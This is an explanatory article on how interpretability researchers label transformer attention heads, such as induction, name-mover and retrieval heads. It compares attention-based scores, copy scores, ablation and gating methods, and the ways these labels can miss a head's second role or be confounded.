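# Selective and Entangled Attention Heads: How Heads Are Labelled and What the Labels Mean

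## What an attention head does and what it means to label one

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token has its own vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), which each layer of the network updates. An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and it carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. Llama 2 70B has 5,120.

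Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute, often give a head a label such as "induction head" or "retrieval head". The label names a role, meaning a function that someone has tested for, such as copying a repeated word. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve prediction, without assigning roles to heads, and researchers look afterwards for heads whose behaviour fits a description. The explanatory note *Attention Head Labels* therefore treats labels as "hypotheses about computations, not stable ontological kinds".

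### The equation of one head

Most later work uses the form that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave to a head. Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$ in the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The shares for each $i$ add up to one, and tokens after $i$ get none. The matrix $W_V$ compresses $x_j$ into a shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and $W_O$ expands the result back to the full width of the residual stream. Two further matrices determine the attention weights:

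$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

$W_Q$ turns the current token's vector into a "query", and $W_K$ turns each candidate's vector into a "key". The dot product of a query and a key is large when the two match, and the softmax converts these scores into shares. $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a workable range.

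The head thus has two parts. The QK circuit, made up of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit, made up of $W_O$ and $W_V$, determines what the head writes when it attends to them. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which a model with only attention layers is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens, because only the OV circuits are still computing anything and they are linear. A heatmap of attention weights, the usual picture of a head, shows only the effect of the QK circuit.

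The split also limits what a single head can do. In a one-layer model, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because neither circuit handles all three words together. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. Some of what a head does is therefore a by-product of its structure, and explaining it doesn't require assigning the head a role.

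### Why researchers study heads one at a time

The usual description of an attention layer joins the heads' short vectors end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same answer in a more useful form:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{H} h^{k}(x)_i$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove or replace one term and leave the others in that layer exactly as they were.

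An attention layer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs, but that does not make a head a natural unit of computation, because later layers receive the total. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests whether heads are such units in transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors, each with its own separate directions in the residual stream. The attention circuits need not also be separated by factor, because the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution.

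Isolating a single head's term in code also takes some care. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output to remove "head $h$". The output matrix had already mixed the heads, so the slice contained contributions from all of them. Huang compared this with zeroing the head's vector before the mixing. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

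### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means replacing a head's output and measuring what changes. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as a switch $\xi_k$ in front of each term of the sum. Setting $\xi_k = 0$ is zero ablation. It is easy to do, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset, and removing that offset can cause damage unrelated to the role being tested.

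Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a chosen set of prompts. This removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what is constant, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from another prompt, and repeats this over many prompts. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, resample ablation averages the effects of many replacements, whereas mean ablation inserts a single average output.

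How much the choice of ablation method matters seems to depend on the case. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), knocking out the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school maths problems lowered performance by about 41 percent under zero ablation and 36 percent under mean ablation. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), the workable versions of mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another. The paper therefore used zero ablation and claimed only that the heads are necessary for the task.

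Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". We save a component's output on the Louvre prompt, then substitute it for that component's output on the Colosseum prompt. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Patching traces only the differences between the two prompts, so it would not reveal a component that registers only that the text is English.

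The direction of the patch matters too, because a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to restore it, or the reverse. To test whether it is necessary, researchers move its activations from an altered prompt into the original one, which is the same operation as resample ablation. To test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, they move its activations from the original prompt into the altered one.

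### The indirect-object prompt

Several studies of attention heads use the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which readers complete with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task. A simple way to find the answer is to list the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

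GPT-2 small does this well. Over 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, though the right name's probability averaged only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which used its own prompts and scoring, reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model, so a success rate for this task means little without the scoring rule.

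The prompt is popular because small edits isolate single properties. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" changes the answer but keeps the grammar. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" swaps which name is the answer without changing the opening clause. Wang and colleagues computed their mean ablations by averaging over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which removed the information that one name repeats and kept the grammar.

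### Five common labels

A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information from that earlier token to the current one. In "The cat sat", it adds to the representation of "sat" the information that the previous token was "cat".

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends to the earlier "sat" and makes "sat" more likely to come next. It can find "sat" because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded there that the preceding token was "cat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two behaviours on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of that attended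 token (copying).

A name-mover head attends from the end of the indirect-object prompt to "Mary" and raises the probability that the model outputs "Mary". Wang and colleagues found three of these heads in GPT-2 small. They also found two heads that attend to names in the same way but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the probability of the name. You could not distinguish these two heads from the name movers by looking only at an attention heatmap.

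A retrieval head copies requested facts out of a long text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside thousands of words of unrelated text and asked a model about it. When the model produces "sandwich", a retrieval head attends most strongly to that word in the hidden sentence.

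A function-vector head carries the task that a few examples demonstrate. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", these heads carry something like "give the opposite". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them by taking each head's average output on prompts with correct examples and patching it into prompts with scrambled answers. They kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer across many tasks. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, adding the summed outputs of ten such heads to prompts with no examples raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent.

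These labels rest on different kinds of evidence, and one head can have two of them. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ranks heads on both the induction and the function-vector measure. For its ablations, it excludes from each measure's list any head in the top 2 percent on the other measure.

### How a head gets its label

Researchers were labelling attention heads before today's chatbots existed. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and named heads by where they looked: at a neighbouring word (positional), at a grammatically related word (syntactic), or at the rarest word in the sentence. They could remove 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence with almost no loss in translation quality, and the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. In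 the same year, other researchers showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit such results with moving the field from observing heads to intervening on them. That shift led to the induction label in 2021, from work on toy models, and the name-mover label in 2022, from work on GPT-2 small. Researchers have since applied the induction label to much larger networks.

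The procedure for labelling heads has changed less than the models have. A researcher chooses prompts that should reveal the role, scores every head on them, sets a cutoff, and labels the heads that score above it. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 hidden-sentence tests per model and scored each head by the share of the answer's tokens that it copied. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1, and 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified. Switching off the top-scoring heads impaired retrieval far more than switching off random ones.

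Each of these steps involves a choice that the name doesn't show. The retrieval score, for example, counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that this score can miss heads that find a relevant passage without repeating its words, and proposes another score with a similar name. Two papers on "retrieval heads" can therefore describe different sets of heads.

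### Entangled heads, distributed roles and confounded labels

A head that scores high both on indirect-object prompts and on prompts with a hidden sentence may have two roles. It may instead do a small part of each task, alongside a dozen other heads. Or its scores may reflect something that both sets of prompts contain, such as a repeated word. The scores can look the same in all three cases.

A head is entangled if it responds to several of the tested roles, or if several of them fail without it. Most papers call such heads "polysemantic". A head is selective if a single tested role stands well above the rest. Two heads in the indirect-object circuit may be entangled. They pass the induction test on random tokens, but in this sentence their output carries the position of the first "John" to later heads rather than predicting the next word. Wang and colleagues patched these heads and the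 related duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences in which that position information was altered. This lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by at least 88 percent as much as patching the later heads directly. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8 percent of that effect. It is debatable whether these heads have two roles, because they attend to the same place in both cases and only the use of their output differs. Researchers would count one role if they define roles by attention, but two if they define them by effect on the output.

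Several heads together implement a distributed role, such as name moving in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the margin between "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5 percent because other heads took over, an effect called self-repair. Masking some of a model's retrieval heads instead produces a partial answer that mentions the sandwich but leaves out the park. Removing heads one at a time from a group that shares a role can make each of them look unimportant.

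A label is confounded when its score may reflect something that only varies along with the role. Huang selected the five GPT-2 small heads whose removal did the most harm on a word-copying task. On fresh examples, removing them lowered log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats (a nat is the natural-log unit), against 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. Removing them also hurt the model on arithmetic, so this difference alone doesn't show that they are copying heads. The harm to copying exceeded the harm to arithmetic by only 0.139 nats, a margin that random sets of heads matched or beat about 8 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time in a larger rerun. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and part of the score may reflect general damage to the model from removing them.

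## Labelling heads by where they look

The easiest evidence to collect for a label is the attention pattern, because one run of the model yields the attention weights of every head. The rules used since 2019 to turn these weights into labels differ enough that the same head can get one label, two or none.

### Counting where the largest weight falls

Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. In practice, this position was one place before or after the current word. The size of the weight doesn't matter under this rule, so a head that gave the previous word 0.2 of its attention, and every other word less, would qualify. However, the positional heads they found had an average largest weight above 0.8.

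Labelling a head as syntactic requires a baseline, because grammatically related words are often neighbours. Voita and colleagues used a parser to mark the relations in each sentence, then counted how often a head's largest weight linked, say, a verb to its object. They compared this with always guessing the word at the most common distance for that relation, and a head had to do at least 10 percent better. In one English–Russian model, the best verb-to-object head was right 78 percent of the time, against 41 percent for guessing. The best adverb-to-verb head was right 52 percent of the time, against 46. That is 6 percentage points above the baseline but 13 percent better in relative terms, so whether the head passes depends on which measure the threshold uses.

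### The induction score

An induction head has no fixed relative position to check, because the earlier copy of a token can be anywhere. Researchers therefore build prompts in which they know where it is. They draw $n$ random tokens and write the block twice, so that nothing except the repetition helps to predict the second half. At position $i$ in the second half, the earlier copy of the current token is at $i-n$ and the token that followed it is at $i-n+1$. The induction score is the average attention to that following token:

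$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

If the block is "cup road blue seven", the second "cup" should attend to the first "road", and the second "road" to the first "blue". A perfect induction head scores 1. With a block of 50 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Researchers average over many random blocks, and varying the block length $n$ also helps. If $n$ never changes, the target is always $n-1$ tokens back, so a head that always attends to that distance, regardless of the tokens, would also score 1.

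The score measures prefix matching but not copying, the other half of Olsson and colleagues' definition. It also has no set cutoff, so a researcher has to choose one or take the top few heads.

### Attention entropy

Entropy measures how concentrated a head's attention is, wherever it falls. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, use the normalised form

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log F}\sum_{k=1}^{F} A_k \log A_k$$

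where $A_k$ is the share of attention on item $k$ and $F$ is the number of items the head can attend to. A value of 0 means that one item gets everything, and 1 means an even spread. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12. The division by $\log F$ matters because the highest possible raw entropy grows with the number of items. In their study one dataset had 4 items and another had 35, which makes the raw maximum about 2.6 times larger for the second.

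Gupta and colleagues also warn against averaging attention patterns across prompts before computing entropy. If a head puts all its attention on the third token in one prompt and on the ninth in another, its entropy is zero both times. The averaged pattern, however, makes the head seem to divide its attention equally between two tokens. An induction head moves its attention from prompt to prompt in this way, so averaging first would make it look unfocused.

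Low entropy doesn't identify a head's role, because a previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token both score near zero. Voita and colleagues used a similar measure called "confidence", which is the average of a head's largest attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence symbol.

### Testing each role separately

In *The heads hypothesis* (2021), Pande, Budhraja and colleagues wanted one score that would work for every role. A 90 percent rule for one role is hard to compare with a 10 percent rule for another, and other researchers had used different methods, including an image classifier applied to attention heatmaps. Pande and colleagues studied the 144-head version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions at once.

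For each role they listed the tokens that a head with that role should attend to from a given token, and called this set a sieve. The local sieve holds the token itself and two neighbours on each side. The syntactic sieve comes from a parser, the block sieve is the token's own sentence, and the delimiter sieve holds the markers that BERT needs at the start of a text and at the end of each sentence. The score compares attention inside the sieve with attention in general:

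$$\beta = \frac{\text{average attention per token in the sieve}}{\text{average attention per token in the whole input}}$$

Evenly spread attention gives $\beta = 1$. Pande and colleagues computed $\beta$ on 1,000 inputs and gave the head the role if its mean was significantly above 3 in a one-tailed test at the 5 percent level. If a head's scores have a standard deviation of 3, its mean must exceed about 3.16 to pass. This margin matters for heads with skewed scores. Pande and colleagues show one whose mean is above 3 but which fails the test.

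The test accounts for chance variation in the sampled inputs, but Pande and colleagues still had to choose the threshold. They used 3, the smallest whole number above the overall mean score of about 2.8. Only 1.8 percent of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, so few decisions were close.

Pande and colleagues tested each role independently, so a head could have several. Averaged over four versions of BERT, each fine-tuned for a different task, 73 percent of heads were delimiter heads and only 9 percent had no role. When they divided the four roles into nine finer ones, one head in the question-answering version had eight. About 71 percent of syntactic heads were also local heads. A head with both labels may have only one function, because an adjective usually stands next to its noun and a head that attends to neighbouring words will often attend from one to the other. Pande and colleagues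 draw the same conclusion, and report correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 between the local and syntactic scores.

A head's maximum score, reached when all its attention is inside the sieve, is the number of tokens in the input divided by the number in the sieve. For the block role, with two sentences in the input, this maximum averages about 2 across all tokens. No head should then reach 3, yet Pande and colleagues report block heads in many layers. The token count probably includes the padding that fills short inputs up to a fixed length. If so, the amount of padding affects the label.

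### The selectivity ratio in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) applies a similar ratio to text-generating models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. The method first ranks heads by how much their outputs vary across prompts, summed over training. It then screens heads by their attention, and this step supplies the labels. Finally, it ablates the heads that pass and compares the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

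Xu defines six classes by their targets. From the current token, a head may attend to the token after an earlier copy (induction), the previous token, an earlier copy itself (duplicate-token), the first token of the text, the current token, or the tokens two to five places back (local). For each class the printed formula is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

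where $T$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $k$ the number of target positions. The denominator is the attention that each non-target position would get if the head spread its attention evenly over them. A head joins the class in which its ratio is highest, provided that the ratio is at least 30×. To choose heads for ablation Xu sets stricter cutoffs, 50× for induction and 100× for previous-token heads.

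These cutoffs are far above chance. Xu recomputed the induction ratio with a random position as the target, 500 times per model, and a ratio of 2× already exceeded the 99th percentile of the results in every model checked. The cutoffs therefore select for sharpness, and how sharp a head must be depends on the length of the prompt. Take a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on a single target:

$$T=64:\quad 0.9 \times 63 \approx 57 \qquad\qquad T=256:\quad 0.9 \times 255 \approx 230$$

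The head behaves identically in both prompts, but it fails the 100× cutoff in the short one and passes easily in the long one. No head could pass in a 64-token prompt, because even perfect attention scores only 63×. Xu's synthetic prompts all have 256 tokens, so heads within the study can be compared with each other. Using the same cutoffs on shorter prompts will find fewer heads.

### Which baseline gives 81,792×

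The printed formula limits every ratio to at most the number of tokens, and to 255× when there is one target among 256 tokens. Xu nevertheless reports ratios of 81,792× for a previous-token head in Pythia 160M, from a family of openly released models, and about 98 million× for a head in the larger Pythia 1B.

Two other passages in the paper suggest that the denominator was measured. In a close study of the 51-million-parameter model, Xu divides a head's attention to the target by its attention to an average other position, a baseline listed as 0.003 or 0.004. In describing the set-up, Xu also mentions that baseline values in early checkpoints of Pythia 1B were too small for 16-bit numbers to represent. A constant such as 1/255 would be large enough. Xu never states that the six-class scores use this measured baseline, but it would explain values that are impossible under the printed formula.

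If $a$ is the attention on a single target, and the remainder falls on the other $T-1$ positions, the measured version is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{(1-a)/(T-1)}$$

The head with 0.9 on its target now scores 567× in 64 tokens and 2,295× in 256. It passes the 100× cutoff in both, although the score still depends on prompt length. In a 256-token prompt, a ratio of 81,792× corresponds to about 99.7 percent of the head's attention, while 99 percent gives about 25,000× and 99.9 percent about 255,000×. A tenfold difference between two previous-token heads can therefore come from less than one percentage point of attention.

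At the lower end, the two baselines nearly agree. In a 256-token prompt, a head reaches 30× with about 12 percent of its attention on the target under the printed formula, and about 11 percent under the measured baseline. A head can easily reach 30× for two or three classes at once.

### How the highest class hides a second role

In Xu's example from Pythia 410M, head 14 in layer 11 scores 287× for the first token and 124× for induction, so it passes the rule's 30× cutoff for both classes. Labelling it by its highest score makes it a first-token head and omits induction, although removing this head alone halved the model's performance on the induction prompts. The label therefore makes an apparently entangled head look selective.

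First-token attention is especially likely to mask other roles because it is so common. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains, a pattern known as an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention shares must add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In the three models of about a billion active parameters that Xu tested, the first token was the highest class for between 54 and 78 percent of all heads.

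Xu's remedy is to screen every head for one role at a time and ignore its highest class, much as Pande and colleagues had done. The highest-class rule found one induction head among the 80 top-ranked heads of Pythia 410M, while screening all 384 heads for induction alone, at 50×, found eleven. Part of the difference comes from the ranking, since only three of the eleven were in its top 30.

The rules can label the same head very differently. For example, a hypothetical head might put 0.6 of its attention on the first token of a 256-token prompt, 0.3 on the induction target, and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other tokens.

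| Rule, applied to this head | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the largest weight, as in Voita and colleagues | first token every time | first-token |
| Induction score | 0.30 | depends on the cutoff |
| Normalised entropy | 0.26 | concentrated, no role named |
| Separate tests against a threshold of 3, as in Pande and colleagues | 154 and 77 | first-token and induction |
| Highest class at 30×, printed baseline, as in Xu | 153× and 77× | first-token |
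| Induction screen at 50×, printed baseline, as in Xu | 77× | induction |

Allowing two labels doesn't show what the head does. A head that averages 0.6 on the induction target and 0.3 on the first token could divide its attention this way in every prompt. It could also attend fully to the induction target in some prompts and to the first token in others, in which case induction might be its only role and the first token its default. Distinguishing these cases requires the scores for individual prompts.

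### Two sets of labels for GPT-2 small

Real labels also differ between studies of the same model. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use weights alone to measure how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. To check whether the overlaps made sense, they started from the labels that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small's heads in the indirect-object study.

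Yamagiwa and colleagues revised the list of labelled heads from Wang and colleagues, who had named three duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated token to its earlier copy: heads 1 and 10 in layer 0, and head 0 in layer 3. When Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the scoring, head 5 in layer 0 had the highest duplicate-token score, and they replaced head 10 in that layer with it. They also found many more previous-token and induction heads than duplicate-token heads. They re-scored those two classes and labelled the heads in the top ten of each that had no label yet.

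Both lists could be right. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that take part in one task, whereas a ranking by score picks out any head that shows the pattern, whether or not the task uses it. A top-ten rule also differs from a cutoff because it selects ten heads in every model, however weak their scores. Only unlabelled heads could gain a label, so a name mover that ranked high for induction would have stayed a name mover. This hides a head's second role, as the highest-class rule does.

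### Selective attention without an effect on the output

None of these rules measure what the head writes or whether later layers use it. Voita and colleagues also traced each prediction back through the network to estimate how much every head had contributed. The heads with the sharpest attention were mostly the ones that contributed most. The main exception was the top contributor in the first layer, whose largest attention weight was low on average. This head attends to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66 percent of the sentences where that word was reasonably uncommon.

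A head can also attend sharply but have little effect. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied the same screen-and-ablate method to four more complex tasks, including the indirect-object task, in three models. The method worked in each model, but the heads it identified for a task were not consistent across models.

The clearest case comes from TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from the other rows. Gupta and colleagues studied the part that attends across columns, which has 18 layers of three heads. In one task, the model had to predict $a \cdot b + c$ from the columns $a$, $b$ and $c$. Head 0 and Head 2 in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, each with a normalised entropy of 0.22. Removing Head 0 from that layer barely changed the predictions, but removing Head 2 changed them by 0.076 standard deviations,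 about five times the largest effect of removing Head 0 or Head 1 from any layer.

The pattern held on a second task, in which the model predicted the square of the sum of 50 columns. The first-layer entropies were 0.22 for Head 0 and 0.24 for Head 2, and again only Head 2 had a sizeable effect in that layer, at 0.066 standard deviations. Heads with similar entropy may attend to different columns, and Gupta and colleagues did not map which ones each head attends to. They also describe selective attention as necessary for a head to matter. Two artificial datasets cannot establish that, and the rare-word head casts doubt on it. Head 0 is still a counterexample to inferring importance from selective attention, because an entropy cutoff would pick out both heads in that layer, although the predictions depend noticeably only on Head 2.

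## Labelling heads by what they write and what fails without them

An attention pattern shows where a head reads. To find out what the head contributes, researchers examine the vector it writes, or remove the head and see which tasks the model does worse on. Neither test by itself establishes the head's role, because later layers may not use what the head writes, and other heads may compensate when it is removed.

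### Copy scores

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers in GPT-2 small copy names in general or only in their test sentences. They took the residual-stream vector at a name, early in the network, and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They then applied the unembedding matrix, which the model uses at its last step to turn a residual-stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit is among the five highest.

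All three name movers scored above 95 percent, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues also scored the two heads that lower the probability of the name, after reversing the sign of their output. Those heads scored 98 percent, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

### Reading relations from the weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this idea to 20 relations, such as country to capital and verb to past tense. Their method, MAPS, doesn't run the model at all. It turns each head into a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

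$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Row $s$ of $E$ is the vector with which token $s$ enters the network, $W_{VO}$ is the OV circuit written as one matrix, and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. The entry $M_{st}$ estimates how much the head raises the logit of token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. For a relation $R$ with a list $D_R$ of word pairs, such as (France, Paris), the head's score is

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the top } k \text{ entries of row } s\,\big]$$

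For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, whose vocabulary is more than twice as large. A head gets the label if $\phi_R$ reaches 15 percent. Elhelo and Geva chose this threshold partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads, so a head is unlikely to pass by chance, but one that passes may still miss the capital for 85 percent of countries.

To check the scores, the researchers ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded whether each head's real output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores and the real outputs had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations when each head could attend only to the word in question. With normal attention, the correlation stayed at 0.85 for capitals but fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for a word's last letter. The weights determine what a head would write from a given token, but on a real prompt the head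 may be attending to a different token.

Removing the heads with the highest scores for a relation also lowered accuracy on that relation, as expected. In Pythia 12B, it reduced accuracy on capitals from 97 percent to zero without lowering accuracy on other relations, while removing random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95 percent. The effect was less specific for comparatives ("fast" to "faster"), where accuracy fell from 91 to 20 percent but accuracy on the control relations also fell, from 92 to 63 percent. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time from this model, so these results support the label for the group rather than for any one head in it.

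MAPS recovered the name movers and found 25 more heads in GPT-2 small that perform similar operations. These heads may copy names in other contexts but not in the indirect-object sentences. The method does not analyze the QK circuit, covers only relations between pairs of single tokens, and works less well in early layers, whose outputs may not yet correspond to words.

### Direct contribution to the logits

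A third score uses what the head wrote on an actual prompt. If $c_h$ is the head's output at the last position, and $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the unembedding vectors of two candidate answers, the head's direct contribution is

$$c_h \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

A positive value means the head favours the right answer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the contributions of all components add up to the model's final margin between the two answers, apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plotted every head's contribution to the correct answer on a long-context retrieval task. Only a few heads in each layer contributed much.

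The score omits anything a head contributes through later heads, such as the position information that the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on.

### Writers and cancellers

A list of heads ranked by the size of their effect can include both heads that help with a task and heads that hinder it, yet researchers often describe the top of the list as the heads that perform the task. Han-yu Wang (not the Wang of the indirect-object study) found this in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), which gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of digits and asked for the label of a fifth. In "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," the hidden rule is that the label is A if the digits add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. One family of rules used comparisons like this and the other used divisibility, which made six combinations of model and task.

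Wang shortlisted heads whose direct contribution changed when the example labels were shuffled, along with the heads whose contributions were largest in either direction. For each one, Wang took pairs of prompts with the same final digits but different rules, and patched only the head's direct route to the output. The head's effect is the resulting change as a share of the whole difference between the two prompts. Wang labelled a head a "writer" if its effect was statistically significant and at least 5 percent towards the right answer, and a "canceller" if it was at least 5 percent in the other direction. The six combinations yielded 54 writer labels and 27 canceller labels.

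The effects of removing heads matched their labels on 500 new prompts for each combination. Removing the writers always lowered the margin between the right and wrong labels, by 0.25 to 0.99 nats. Removing the cancellers always raised it, by 0.13 to 0.29 nats, and raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Before any heads were removed, the models' accuracy was only 55 to 61 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, so the cancellers were suppressing an answer that the models barely favoured.

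In Pythia 410M on the comparison rules, removing the writers lowered the margin by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Someone who ablated only the whole group would have concluded that it did nothing. But the exact balance depends on the method. When Wang replaced the outputs with their averages instead of zeros, removing both groups lowered the margin by 0.17 nats.

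Ranking heads by the size of the ablation effect favoured cancellers on the comparison rules and writers on the divisibility rules. On the comparison rules, the top 20 heads of each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, they included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers.

The sign of a head's effect can also change with the task. The cancellers that Wang found in Pythia 410M on the comparison rules supported correct answers on antonyms, where removing them lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56. The label "canceller" therefore describes what a head does on a particular task. Wang also did not compare this shortlist with the heads that Todd and colleagues' original procedure would select, so the "function-vector heads" of the title are only candidates.

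### Causal Head Gating

The ablations so far remove heads that a researcher has already picked out. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, gave every head a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and fitted all the gates together. The model's own weights stay fixed. The fitting minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

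where $y$ is the correct continuation of prompt $x$ and $\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$ is a quantity that rises as the gate opens. The first term opens the gates of heads that help with the task and closes those of heads that hurt. On its own, it can't distinguish a head that the task needs from one that makes no difference, because nothing pushes the second head's gate in either direction and it may simply stay open.

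The second term resolves this. Nam and colleagues first fitted the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then fitted them twice more from that starting point, once with a small pressure to open ($G^+$) and once with a small pressure to close ($G^-$). Only the gates of heads that don't matter should follow the pressure.

| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
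| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A gate that ends at 0.95 when pushed to open and at 0.05 when pushed to close scores 0.90 for irrelevance and 0.05 for each of the other classes.

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on maths, commonsense and syntax questions. The classes predicted the effects of ablation. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing interfering heads made it more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. About 53 percent of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation on maths, and about 26 percent did on syntax.

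The fits were much less stable for individual heads. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. On syntax, between 68 and 73 percent of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in at least one fit, but at most 1.5 percent were facilitating in all ten. On maths, 18 to 38 percent were facilitating in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a fit finds one of them. If so, a head's class depends on which other heads the fit has kept, and a class from a single fit is weak evidence that the model needs that head. The share of fits in which the head gets the class is more informative.

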